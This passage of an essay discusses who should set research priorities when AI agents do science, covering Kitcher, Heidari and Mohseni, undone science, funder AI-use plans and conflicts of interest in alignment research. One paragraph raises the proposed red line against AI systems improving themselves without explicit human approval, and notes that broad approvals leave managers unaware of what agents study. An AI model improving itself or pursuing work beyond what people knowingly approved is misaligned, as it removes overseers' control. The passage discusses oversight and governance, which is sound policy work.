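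In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that the significance of a research question depends on human interests as well as facts. In his view, research priorities should therefore reflect what well-informed representatives of the people affected would agree on. Scientists would contribute expert knowledge, including what is feasible, but their own curiosity would not determine the priorities.

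Heidari and Mohseni combine elements of both views. They would give the public and its institutions authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, and scientists authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. They admit that the boundary is unclear, because how much evidence is enough can depend on who would suffer from a mistake. They think neither kind of authority should pass to AI, though AI systems may propose questions and people may delegate many routine choices to them.

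One objection to keeping people in charge of choosing research problems is that an AI system might represent the public's values better than scientists and funders do now. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this is possible but compare the choice to an election. Even a perfect prediction of the result would not replace the vote, because people form their values partly by deliberating, and the decision gets its authority from that process. The comparison is persuasive for major public priorities but less so for a company's research agenda, which the public does not vote on. Keeping people in charge there may only mean keeping the company's managers in charge.

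Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that communities or advocacy groups want but that institutions leave unfunded or ignore, such as studies of the pollution near a particular factory. AI could reduce this problem by making such studies cheaper. But AI could also make the problem worse, because agents tend to choose subjects with plenty of data, and neglected subjects tend to have little.

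*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that the Genesis Mission, a US government program to speed up science with AI, follows the agenda of the institutions that built it, under an administration that had downgraded climate research. It predicts that nobody will need to forbid other questions, because research outside the program will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. Resources are already moving in that direction. According to *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026), major funders are prioritizing AI while funding for other research is under threat.

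Companies that control AI systems may direct them toward profitable products and away from neglected diseases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends public consultation, patient involvement, transparent priorities and a way to appeal research decisions. Consultation takes time, so it is better suited to choosing research areas and reserving effort for them than to approving each experiment.

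Existing rules barely address who should choose research problems. Heidari and Mohseni find that guidance such as the European Commission's rests mainly on accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification. Guidance organized by stage of research mostly covers recording where people used AI, not deciding where they should use it. Heidari and Mohseni propose that funders require applicants to submit an AI-use plan explaining which stages will use AI and how the team will keep control of the research. Such a plan would be of limited use if nobody compared it with what the agents later did. They also propose that funders deliberately support a wide range of questions. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* suggests that laboratories, journals and professional societies decide which tasks should not be automated at all.

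In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy et al., 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who approves a budget for a thousand agents has arguably approved whatever those agents study, but may not know what that is.

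In alignment research, the company that wants to release a model usually also decides which of the model's dangers to investigate. Its staff have the best access to the model and understand the practical limits, so it makes sense for them to manage most of the work. But they have a financial interest in reassuring answers. A company could reduce this conflict by letting an outside group, such as a public AI safety institute, add a few questions to the agenda each quarter and publish any that the company declined to study.
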